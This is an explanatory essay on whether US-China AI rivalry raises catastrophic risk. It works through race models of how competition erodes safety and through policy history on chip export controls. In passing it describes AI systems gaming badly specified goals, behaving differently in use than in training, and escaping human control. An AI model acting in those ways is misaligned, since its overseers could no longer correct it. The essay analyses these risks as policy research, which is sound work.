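# Does US-China competition make an AI catastrophe more likely? The arguments and how AI safety researchers' views have changed

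## The claim, its three parts and the people who argue about it

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and researchers, companies and politicians disagree about whether competition between them makes an AI catastrophe more likely. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, asked companies and governments to slow the growth of AI capabilities (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The next day, President Donald Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", and House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that if Congress rushed to regulate AI "we will lose the race to China" (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*).

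Johnson's answer combines several claims, and plenty of people accept one of them while rejecting another. A few terms have to come first.

### The technology in dispute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at almost all cognitive work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) compares the possible gap to the one between people and frogs or fieldmice. It cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, whose estimates gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people on nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimated timelines have shortened considerably since then, and many people now expect AGI within a decade.

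The step from AGI to superintelligence could be quick because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building its successors. If this happens, a lead of a few months could widen until the country in front has a decisive strategic advantage, a technological superiority large enough to dominate all rivals.

Alignment is the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals that people intend. Rendall and colleagues describe two ways to fail at it. Designers may specify the goal badly, so that the system finds an unintended way to score well. Or training may reward the right behaviour without determining why the system behaves that way, so it may act quite differently in use. People fear that such failures could lead to loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals that nobody intended and that people can no longer correct. Catastrophic risk is a wider term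 for the chance of mass death or a lasting loss of human control, whether through AI acting on its own, misuse or war.

Compute, the computing power used to train and run models, comes from specialised chips, and Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. US export controls limit the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, but the government has not applied these controls steadily. For example, it has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues read this as a sign that the US has not consistently behaved like a country in a race.

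### Three claims

The race claim is that the United States and China are racing towards AGI or superintelligence. The risk claim is that this competition raises the risk of catastrophe. The speed claim is that the competition gives the United States a reason to move faster or relax safety.

Johnson asserted the race claim and a version of the speed claim. He did not address the risk claim, though he said he wanted technology companies to take the lead in making AI safer. Politicians in both American parties support the race claim. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a May 2025 Senate hearing at which Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, said that "America has to beat China in the AI race" and Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said that "we want to win against China".

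Rendall and colleagues reject the race claim, at least for now. They write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", but that American talk of a race could push it into one. They still accept the risk claim in a conditional form, that such a race would be extremely dangerous if it began.

The investor Marc Andreessen holds nearly the reverse view. In an essay opposing AI safety regulation, which Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes, he wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". On that view, the contest is real and the danger is that the US loses it, so rules that slow American companies add to the danger.

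Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* essays of June 2024 are the best-known case for an American lead. He took misalignment seriously but still wanted the United States to compete fiercely, because he thought a country well ahead could use part of its lead for alignment work when it mattered most. He therefore accepted half of the speed claim (go faster) and rejected the other half (relax safety). In his September essay, Amodei also wants to preserve the American lead, but he thinks developers can slow down without giving it up.

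The speed claim does not follow from the race and risk claims alone. It also depends on judging that a Chinese lead would be worse than the added danger of the US hurrying, and that US hurrying would not simply make China hurry too. Much of the disagreement between serious people on both sides is about these two judgements.

### What it would mean for the rivalry to drive risk

Saying that the rivalry drives catastrophic risk means that the risk would be lower without it, all else being equal. The fact that AI is getting more dangerous while the two governments get on badly is not enough to show this.

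Commercial competition among companies within one country is the main alternative explanation for unsafe haste. Even if the US and China got along as well as the US and Britain do, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still compete for customers, staff and investors. If they would cut just as many corners then, the rivalry between the countries isn't adding to the problem. Amodei himself blames "commercial incentives" for making the risks worse. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, thinks superintelligence is a fantasy, but he argues that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race to build it grow careless about the damage they do on the way. He has in mind people at OpenAI and Anthropic, and his argument doesn't depend on competition with China.

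The two kinds of competition are hard to separate in practice. The Hoover Institution's *AI and Global Security* (2026) counts two "barely controlled" races, one among roughly five companies and one between the two superpowers. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on role-playing games about the development of advanced AI, reports that races could begin between companies alone, especially where governments let them act freely. In most of the games, though, governments raced through their companies. Players bring their own expectations to such games, so the results are better evidence of which patterns are plausible than of how often they would occur.

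The proxy pattern matters when estimating what the risk would be without the rivalry. If a government leaves its companies unregulated because it fears China, some of the harm that looks commercial is an effect of the rivalry. The rivalry may also lower risk in some ways. Without it, the United States would have much less reason to restrict chip sales, and Chinese developers would have more compute. The claim depends on the net effect, which nobody has measured.

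The closest available estimate comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which reports a Delphi study run in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey over several rounds, see one another's anonymous reasons and may revise their answers. The 272 participants rated 24 risks, and "competitive dynamics" tied for the highest expected severity, at 3.49 out of 5. On average, they gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments added no new safeguards, and a chance below 10% with practical safeguards in place.

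That figure is striking, but it doesn't measure concern about China specifically. The survey's definition covers competition by "AI developers or state-like actors", so a respondent worried only about competition between OpenAI and Google would give the same answer as one worried only about competition between the US and China. The threshold for catastrophe was also fairly low, since $100 billion in financial losses was enough even if nobody died. And the experts judged how much harm competition might do, not how much safer the world would be without the US-China rivalry.

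There are three main routes by which competition could end in catastrophe:

- Developers who dread coming second may test their systems less and drop safeguards to save time, a mechanism that *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out in game theory.
- A government that expects its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage may start a war to prevent it.
- Armed forces that adopt AI in haste may leave leaders too little time to decide in a crisis, or may even delegate decisions about nuclear weapons.

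Commercial competition alone could lead companies to cut testing, but it could not easily cause a preventive war or a rushed military deployment. Those two routes therefore still need to be considered even if companies would behave just as badly without China. It is unclear how likely a preventive war is. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a visible burst of recursive self-improvement might make a country more willing to attack.

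### The AI safety community and its camps

The AI safety community is the loose network of researchers, funders, laboratory staff and policy groups whose main concern is catastrophic risk from AI. It is well funded. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) puts the support for alignment research from one American funder, Open Philanthropy, at $336 million. It also describes the Alignment Project, a British programme funded jointly by governments, companies and philanthropists. AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group critical of the community, objects that treating superintelligence as inevitable makes democratic governance, environmental limits and corporate accountability seem less urgent.

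The community has never had a single view on China or on much else, including roughly how large the danger is. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reproduces published estimates of the probability that AI will end in disaster: above 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to study the problem, 50% for the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and 10–25% for Amodei. The estimates do not cover quite the same outcomes, since Amodei's includes misuse and wars that AI might provoke, but differences in wording do not explain a gap that wide.

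Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion, inside and outside the community, into three doctrines. Under the dominance doctrine, whoever first builds superintelligence gains overwhelming power over everyone else. Under the extinction doctrine, people lose control of superintelligence and humanity dies out or is permanently sidelined. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much human work without overturning the system of states or the basic structure of the economy. Believers in dominance and believers in extinction expect a similar pace of progress, but they disagree about whether the builders of a superintelligence could control it. Who comes first matters greatly if they could, because coming second would then be a disaster, but hardly matters if they could not. One of the authors, Andrea Miotti, has also co-written a plan for restricting superintelligence, so the classification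 comes from a participant in the dispute. It is still useful, and the authors concede that the boundaries between the doctrines are loose and quote Amodei in their accounts of all three.

On the narrower question of what the United States should do about China, four camps are worth distinguishing.

One camp, of which Aschenbrenner is the clearest example, wants the United States to keep or extend its lead. This camp has to show that the winner would actually use its lead to work on safety, and that China would not act to avoid losing.

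A second group wants development to halt. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a moratorium on large new training runs "needs to be indefinite and worldwide". Others, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, signed an open letter in March 2023 that called for a pause of only six months. The hard problem for an international halt is verification, meaning how each side can check that the other is keeping the agreement. This may get harder as better algorithms make dangerous systems possible on ordinary hardware.

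The third camp, which includes Rendall and colleagues, focuses mainly on not starting a race. They doubt that limits on capabilities would hold for long. They prefer joint safety research and sharing alignment methods, even with rivals, because no government gains when another loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States similarly gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

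The most recent camp favours pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Amodei says he came to this view in 2026. He writes that a slowdown "made little sense" in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying them.

Many of the most vocal people in the argument belong to none of these camps, and they tend to question motives. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies treat the warnings as overblown or self-serving. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the laboratory heads to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, but to "stop pretending" that their reasons were purely altruistic, since they would face lawsuits over any damaging cyberattack. Critics of the race narrative question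 motives too. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who has written about AI races since 2018, concludes in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote that the story of China racing to build superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", and much of the lobbying behind it comes from the technology industry.

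## 2013 to 2018: how a race could lower safety, in the first models

The worry that a race would make AI developers careless is now usually about the US and China, but it is older than their contest. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned it into a short mathematical model in which "teams", rather than countries, each want to build the first powerful AI. The model is simple enough to work through by hand, and several later models of competition between states build on it.

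### Two teams that know nothing

Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow a team down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a number µ, with every value equally likely. If µ is large, the teams' capabilities usually differ by more than any team could gain by skimping on safety, so the most skilful team usually wins. If µ is small, a reckless team can easily beat a more skilful one.

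The last parameter is enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds a rival's safe win. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Because the scale runs from disaster to the team's own success, e depends on how bad the team thinks a disaster would be as well as on how much it dislikes its rival. A government that saw extinction as ten times as great a loss as its rival's victory would have an e of 0.1. In the model's terms, people who disagree about whether a Chinese lead would be worse than the dangers of hurrying are largely disagreeing about how high e should be.

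In the next case, neither of the two teams knows its own capability or the other's. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. If both teams have chosen the same safety level s, each wins half the time. One team might then consider lowering its level by a tiny amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, which is the probability that its rival was ahead by less than ε. Each extra win replaces a rival's victory worth s(1 − e) with a victory of its own worth s, a gain of se. The expected benefit is therefore ε × se/µ.
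- Half the time it would have won anyway, and now it wins with a slightly more dangerous AI. The expected cost is ε/2.

The temptation disappears when the benefit equals the loss, which happens at se/µ = 1/2. Each team therefore chooses s = µ/(2e), or complete safety if this is more than 1.

With µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Lowering e to 0.75 reduces that chance to one in three. At e = 0.5, each team chooses complete safety, and the chance is zero. If enmity stays at 1 but skill matters less (µ = 0.5), the chance of disaster is 75%.

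Neither team gains from cutting corners when both do it. In the 50% case, each team still wins half the time, as it would if both took every precaution, but its expected payoff is 0.25 instead of 0.5. Both would willingly sign an agreement to be safe, and both would then be tempted to break it. The percentages are not forecasts, since nobody has measured µ or e for any real competition. The model is useful for showing whether a change raises or lowers the risk.

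### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues then give the teams more information, and the danger tends to rise.

If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, a weak team drops nearly all its precautions, because skipping them hurts it only if it wins, which is unlikely. Somewhat stronger teams expect this and cut their own safety to stay ahead. With two teams, a team with capability x chooses safety level s = x/(1 + e), again capped at 1.

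If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety depends on the gap, Δ, between the best team and the second best. To overtake, the second team would have to set its safety Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety is s, overtaking is worth s − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. These are equal when s = Δ/e, so that is the most safety the leader can keep without giving its rival a reason to overtake. At e = 1, a leader with a gap of 0.5 can keep half its safety, but a leader with a gap of 0.1 can keep only a tenth, which means a 90% chance of disaster.

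Averaging over all the capabilities that two teams might have, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| µ | e | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Both know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |
| 3 | 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor each other's. Armstrong and colleagues treat this as an example of an information hazard, a case in which true knowledge does harm. They overstate the result in their abstract, where they write that the danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. In the second and third rows, two teams are safer when they know each other's capabilities as well as their own than when each knows only its own. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge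 this in the body of the paper for low µ and low e.

Where skill matters a great deal, as in the bottom row, openness is more dangerous than secrecy. A dangerous win under secrecy requires both teams to be weak, which quickly becomes rare as µ grows. When capabilities are public, the teams only need to be close in capability, which happens more often.

In the middle column, where µ = 1, the chance of disaster under secrecy is at least a third for any e above zero. That is hard to believe when e is so small that teams barely mind losing, and it's a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

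The assumption that a team doesn't know its own capability seemed fairly realistic to Armstrong and colleagues in 2013. They thought organisations knew what staff and money they had, but not how hard AI would be to build or which route would lead to it.

Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster. With µ = 1 and e = 1, going from two uninformed teams to five raises it from 50% to 80%. If all capabilities are public, it rises from 67% to 83%. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. At µ = 10, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

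Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge would help in most situations. The number of teams in AI today is less clear, since there are two if governments run national projects but more if the competitors are companies. The model also gives every pair of teams the same enmity, but two American companies presumably mind each other's success less than the US government minds China's.

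### Adding luck

In the 2013 model, the team with the best score always wins. Ten years later, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the set-up, replaced the teams with two states and added luck. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)].

The number m is the "decisiveness" of the race. At m = 0 the outcome is a coin toss. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 52% of the time at m = 1, 73% at m = 10 and 99% at m = 50. As m grows without limit, luck matters less and less, and the model approaches the 2013 one.

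More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because states are tempted to give up safety only if doing so reliably helps them win. The two papers agree that states that know no one's capability, including their own, are at least as safe as states that know only their own. They differ on what happens when states also know their rivals' capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this added knowledge makes a race more dangerous when the race is highly decisive, above an m of about 6 in their main example, and less dangerous below that.

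Luck makes this difference because, when capabilities are public, the danger comes from states that are nearly level. If a small cut in safety no longer decides who wins, both quickly restore their precautions. When capabilities are secret, much of the danger comes from states that fear they are behind, and these states change their behaviour more slowly when luck matters a little more.

This means openness about capabilities helps early in a race, when nobody knows what will work, but may do harm near the end. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warned that hype could make a race look more decisive than it is. They gave large language models as an example and cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. If the route to AGI now looks clearer as well as shorter, their model implies more caution about publicizing who is ahead.

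They illustrate the model with historical cases, which fit it unevenly. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build intercontinental missiles. When the United States discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. This is a good example of false beliefs starting a build-up. But the United States had more than 1,000 by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it knew it was ahead.

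The atomic bomb fits the point about decisiveness better. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were far surer that a bomb would work. The United States then spent heavily and hurried, in large part because it feared a German bomb. It went ahead with its first test even though some of its physicists still worried about igniting the atmosphere, which their calculations had shown to be improbable. Yet Emery-Xu and colleagues note, citing Daniel Ellsberg, that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose. So a reckless project that starts because of a rivalry can continue without it.

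Other models complicate the formula Δ/e's suggestion that a big lead is safe. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe work by Stafford and others in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. *To regulate or not* (2019) found that the time needed to reach AI supremacy is also crucial.

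### How far the assumptions hold

In the 2013 model, a single winner takes a large prize. An article in Lawfare questions whether the commercial market offers such a prize, because AI products have few of the network effects that would let a first mover stay dominant. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes a similar point about nuclear history. Being first to the bomb plainly mattered during the Second World War, but it is less clear that coming second, third or fourth made much difference in the Cold War.

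If these doubts are right, losing does a developer little harm, so e is low and the race in the model is much safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues make the same point about fighter jets, arguing that even bitter rivals would not give up much safety to be first with the next generation. But developers act on the prize they expect, which may be larger than the real one. In slides for the Future of Life Institute (2019), Ó hÉigeartaigh asks whether there would be "no room for many winners" in a race to AGI, and adds that "beliefs matter".

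The model also assumes a single winner, so only one AI can go wrong, which probably makes it too optimistic. Several companies now test and release frontier models, and one that is behind can still cause an accident. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety affect the risk too. If it matters as much as the winner's, then with µ = 1, e = 1, no luck and no information, each side's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. Each side takes fewer precautions because they now do only half as much to prevent a disaster if it wins.

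Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, questioned in *Superintelligence 28*, the notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book, whether safety always slows development. He pointed out that customers might reward ethical companies, and that AI which works closely with people over long periods may need to be safe to be useful. A speaker quoted by the Future of Life Institute likewise said that developers who cut corners are "also cutting innovation". Another member of the reading group replied to Brundage that his points change little, because the cases that need attention are the ones where incentives discourage safety.

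I think both sides are right about different precautions.

Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it safer and easier to sell, so competition may encourage it. But holding back a finished model for three more months of testing gives competitors time to gain ground. The 2013 race model describes precautions like this delay.

The last assumption is that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. That fits extinction, but many accidents would be more local. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention an anthrax leak from a Soviet weapons laboratory that killed more than 100 people in Sverdlovsk. A developer that expected to bear most of the damage from its own accident would have less reason to rush, since it could leave the risk to its rival.

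Governments may also differ in how much they care about avoiding a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies care more than autocracies do, partly because democracies tend to try harder to limit casualties in war. In their model, a democracy therefore takes fewer precautions when competing with an autocracy than with another democracy. This result depends on their assumption about autocracies, so it isn't evidence that China would be careless with AI.

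The more recent *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) instead lets states choose between racing and pausing, and finds that enough fear of losing control can make pausing the self-interested choice.

### Bostrom on collaboration and openness

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to many more readers. As *Superintelligence 28* summarises it, he warned that if several projects were close to success and the first to succeed stood to gain a great deal, all of them might sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. He proposed collaboration, which he expected to slow progress, reduce conflict, spread ideas about safety and share the benefits more fairly.

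Bostrom wanted collaboration to start early, while nobody knew who would gain most from it. But few people yet thought the subject important enough for a treaty or a joint project, so he proposed beginning with a "common good principle", under which people would develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. One member of the reading group objected that everyone would support this until somebody got ahead, and that the leader would then be unlikely to share. The principle alone would not prevent this, because it includes no means of enforcement.

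Bostrom returned to the subject in 2017, when most leading AI developers published much of their research and OpenAI had made openness part of its brand. His paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* distinguished between the things a developer might share. Publishing source code, scientific results and possibly capabilities could make the race closer near its end, and in a very close race, any safety method that caused a delay might make a developer lose. Openness about safety methods and goals looked beneficial. This advice is more practical than the 2013 finding about information, since a laboratory can publish a safety technique without telling its rivals how to catch up.

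### When talk of a race is itself a risk

By 2017 countries had joined the race. China announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) accepted that some of the race rhetoric reflected real changes in strategy, but asked what harm the rhetoric itself might do.

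David Abel, a researcher who heard them present the paper, recorded their answer in Abel (2018), in *AAAI 2018 Notes*. They divided the risks into three groups:

- **Talk of a race, even if there is none.** It can crowd out the broad public debate that AI needs, and it can start a real race.
- **Talk combined with a real race.** Developers may cut corners on safety, and the risk of conflict between countries rises.
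- **One side winning.** Power becomes concentrated, which brings risks of abuse and further conflict.

Only the corner-cutting in the second group appears in the 2013 model. In that model, a safe win is a complete success for the winner, whatever it then does with its power. So even if someone solved the whole safety problem that Armstrong and colleagues describe, there could still be reason to fear the result. The first group matters because if talk of a race persuades governments that losing would be terrible, it raises e, and the model then gives less safety even though the technology has not changed.

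Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had a plausible mechanism but little direct evidence of how strong it was. Khrushchev's boasts show that words can help start an arms build-up, but not how much a change of language would influence a government that has already decided to race.

They proposed talking instead about AI for the global good, cooperation on safety-critical systems and responsible development that earns public trust. They also wanted to spread the power and benefits of AI widely, so that it would matter less who developed advanced AI first. According to Abel, they told researchers to promote these ideas directly and to lobby policymakers. They added that talking about how powerful AI could become might itself be an information hazard. That warning applied equally to safety researchers, because arguing that the first advanced AI would be extraordinarily dangerous implies that it would be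 extraordinarily powerful.

In these years, people worried about catastrophe fairly consistently advised against encouraging a race. Armstrong and colleagues had suggested building trust between nations, sharing discoveries, merging projects and favouring kinds of research in which recklessness gains little. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership, of the AI company GoodAI, reported on a workshop that looked for other ways to avoid a race. Participants included Cave, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Jaan Tallinn of the Future of Life Institute, and people from the University of Tokyo and Peking University. The subject was still unsettled, and the questions in Rosa (2017) included who the actors were, what incentives they had to cooperate and whether an AI race was "really a negative thing". GoodAI planned to open a public contest in January 2018 for ideas on avoiding a race.

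The argument soon also reached defence experts in Washington. In April 2019, *Killer Apps*, from the Center for a New American Security, argued that the "AI arms race" narrative was mistaken about the risks from AI and created significant new ones.

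## 2017 to 2023: safety researchers doubt the race while backing limits on chips

In July 2017, China's State Council published a plan to make the country "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017) published an English translation, *Full Translation*, within two weeks. The State Council wanted Chinese AI to be "in step with globally advanced levels" by 2020 and some Chinese technologies and applications to lead the world by 2025. It wanted China to reach a world-leading level in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan.

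The State Council presented all this partly as a response to the major developed economies, which were already treating AI as a way to strengthen their competitiveness and security. It admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. It also promised "safe, reliable, and controllable" development, though the dangers it had in mind were mostly ones such as job losses and privacy violations.

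In Washington, the plan's dates got most of the attention. Eric Schmidt, who then chaired Google's parent company Alphabet, summarised them that November at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. According to the transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), he said China would catch up by 2020, "be better than us" by 2025 and "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030. The 2025 claim overstates the plan, which set that goal for only some technologies. Schmidt himself expected the American lead to last about five more years, after which the two countries might be level. He wanted the government to respond as it had to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, and he called for more research funding and easier immigration for computer scientists.

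The Cold War comparison persisted. Bob Work, a former deputy defense secretary, said Schmidt's speech reminded him of Khrushchev banging his shoe at the United Nations, according to Breaking Defense's *Our Artificial Intelligence ‘Sputnik Moment’ Is Now* (2017). In September 2018, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House subcommittee published a report meant to shock Congress and the White House into action, according to Axios' *Sounding an AI alarm in Congress over China* (2018).

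### Checking the claims about China

Some of the people most worried about AI thought the alarm about China was exaggerated, and that the exaggeration was dangerous. Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding disputed the investor Kai-Fu Lee's book *AI Superpowers*, which predicted that China would soon match or overtake the United States, in *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, a November 2018 review in Foreign Affairs.

Lee thought that most of the hard research was over, so success would now go to entrepreneurs who applied it, and that data now mattered more than elite talent. He argued that both trends would favour China. Zwetsloot and colleagues replied that deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress, was still advancing through a stream of smaller innovations, which favoured countries strong in basic research. They also pointed out that data usually helps only with questions closely related to what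 it describes. A record of which news stories Chinese consumers read helps a company predict what they will read next, but it's of little use to an army.

They were sceptical about Chinese state spending too. A $150 billion Chinese semiconductor fund, which other analysts had cited as proof of the country's edge, had invested only $12 billion since 2014. Samsung's chip business alone made nearly $27 billion of capital investments in 2017.

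Helen Toner and Remco Zwetsloot soon joined the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which opened at Georgetown University in 2019 with money from Open Philanthropy, the main funder of AI safety work. One of CSET's first projects was to estimate how much the Chinese government spent on AI research. Existing figures were very large. A speaker at a US Air Force event, for example, had predicted spending of at least $70 billion by 2020, according to the South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought*.

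Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, started from the finance ministry's accounts for 2018 and worked out what share of research spending was likely to concern AI:

- **Basic research.** The ministry reported 64.9 billion yuan. Grants from China's main science foundation suggested that 1–3% of this went to AI, or at most about $290 million.
- **Applied research and development.** The ministry reported 371.8 billion yuan. Acharya and Arnold read the descriptions of 594 projects for which the government had invited proposals. Only 22 were about AI on a strict definition, and 85 on a generous one. They settled on a share of 3–10%, or between $1.6 billion and $5.4 billion.
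- **Military research.** The ministry did not itemise 308.8 billion yuan of its science spending. If all of that was military, 60% of it was research and up to a tenth of the research concerned AI, the total was at most $2.7 billion.

They concluded that China spent a few billion dollars, roughly as much as the United States planned to spend in 2020. They had only low to moderate confidence in that figure, but were more confident that China had not spent tens of billions. The military part of the estimate is the weakest, because it assumes that China's armed forces divide their research money much as civilian agencies do. According to the South China Morning Post, CSET itself later examined more than 18,300 Chinese military contracts and concluded that China's military might be spending as much on AI as the US military, or more.

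The early CSET work was good evidence against the popular claim that China was vastly outspending the United States, but it could not show what China would do if its leaders came to believe that AGI was close.

### The commission and the chip controls

Many of the same people also helped build the case for restricting China's access to chips. The two positions were largely consistent, because China's dependence on imported chips was a reason to doubt that it was about to overtake the United States and would also make restrictions effective.

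Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, had earlier worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom led. In *Preparing the U.S. Economy for an AI Future Through Wise Policy Choices*, his testimony to the House Budget Committee, Matheny (2020) called for the United States and its allies to control exports of the machines that make advanced chips. His CSET colleague Saif Khan told the Senate in March 2021 that such controls would help democracies lead in advanced chips. Khan also wanted the United States to look for ways to work with China to "avoid races to the bottom".

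Matheny also sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a 15-member body created by Congress in 2018 and chaired by Schmidt. In *The Final Report*, published in March 2021, the commissioners warned that the United States was losing its edge in microelectronics and needed to stay "at least two generations ahead" of potential adversaries. They called for $40 billion to expand AI research, which they described as a "modest down payment", according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. They also wrote that "we must win the AI competition", as quoted by The Washington Times (2021).

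In the same report, the commissioners also wanted the White House to identify areas for international cooperation, and they asked for steps to reduce the risks of autonomous weapons, including some with competitors. But critics thought the report's overall effect was to escalate the rivalry. The Nation headlined its article *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race*.

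Several of these people then went into government. Matheny and Khan joined the White House in 2021. Transformer, citing WIRED, attributes the key work on the export controls to Matheny and two other officials with links to CSET, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy is also its main funder. President Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). His staff knew that the United States would have to press its allies to comply and that the controls might hurt the sales of companies such as Nvidia.

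In September 2022, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, went further than the commission and said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, instead of staying a set number of generations ahead. Export controls followed on October 7. *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how they stopped companies such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China. They also restricted China's access to chip-design software, chip-making machines and the parts it would need to build such machines itself.

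People from the AI safety community probably supplied much of the technical detail and some of the urgency for the rule, but the policy already had powerful support. Officials publicly justified it by citing the use of supercomputers to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons and to support surveillance. Defence officials could have reached that position without knowing about AI alignment. Before Biden took office, the Trump administration had also pressed the Dutch government to block the sale of the most advanced chip-making machines to China.

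### Did the controls prevent a race or start one?

Those who backed the controls as a safety measure argued that American developers would feel less pressure to hurry if China fell further behind. Unlike subsidies, the controls also held China back without directly bringing the United States closer to AGI.

Opponents within the community thought the controls were close to a declaration of hostility. They expected China to respond by building its own chip industry and the two economies to separate, which would leave both countries with less to lose from an all-out race. One critic argued that people who wanted to prevent an arms race could not have supported a worse policy.

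In the 2013 race model, when capabilities are public, the most safety a leader can keep is Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity. Supporters of the controls expected them to raise Δ, and opponents expected them to raise e. Both could be right. The controls would then make the race safer only if they increased the lead by a larger proportion than the enmity. If the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity rises from 0.5 to 1, for example, the leader's safety level falls from 0.4 to 0.3.

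Nobody had measured either effect. Some evidence soon emerged that the lead would be hard to preserve. In September 2023, Huawei released a phone with a more advanced Chinese-made processor than the controls were meant to allow, as CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes. China also retaliated with its own restrictions. It had wanted to make its own advanced chips long before October 2022, so it is hard to know how much of its later effort to do so was caused by the controls.

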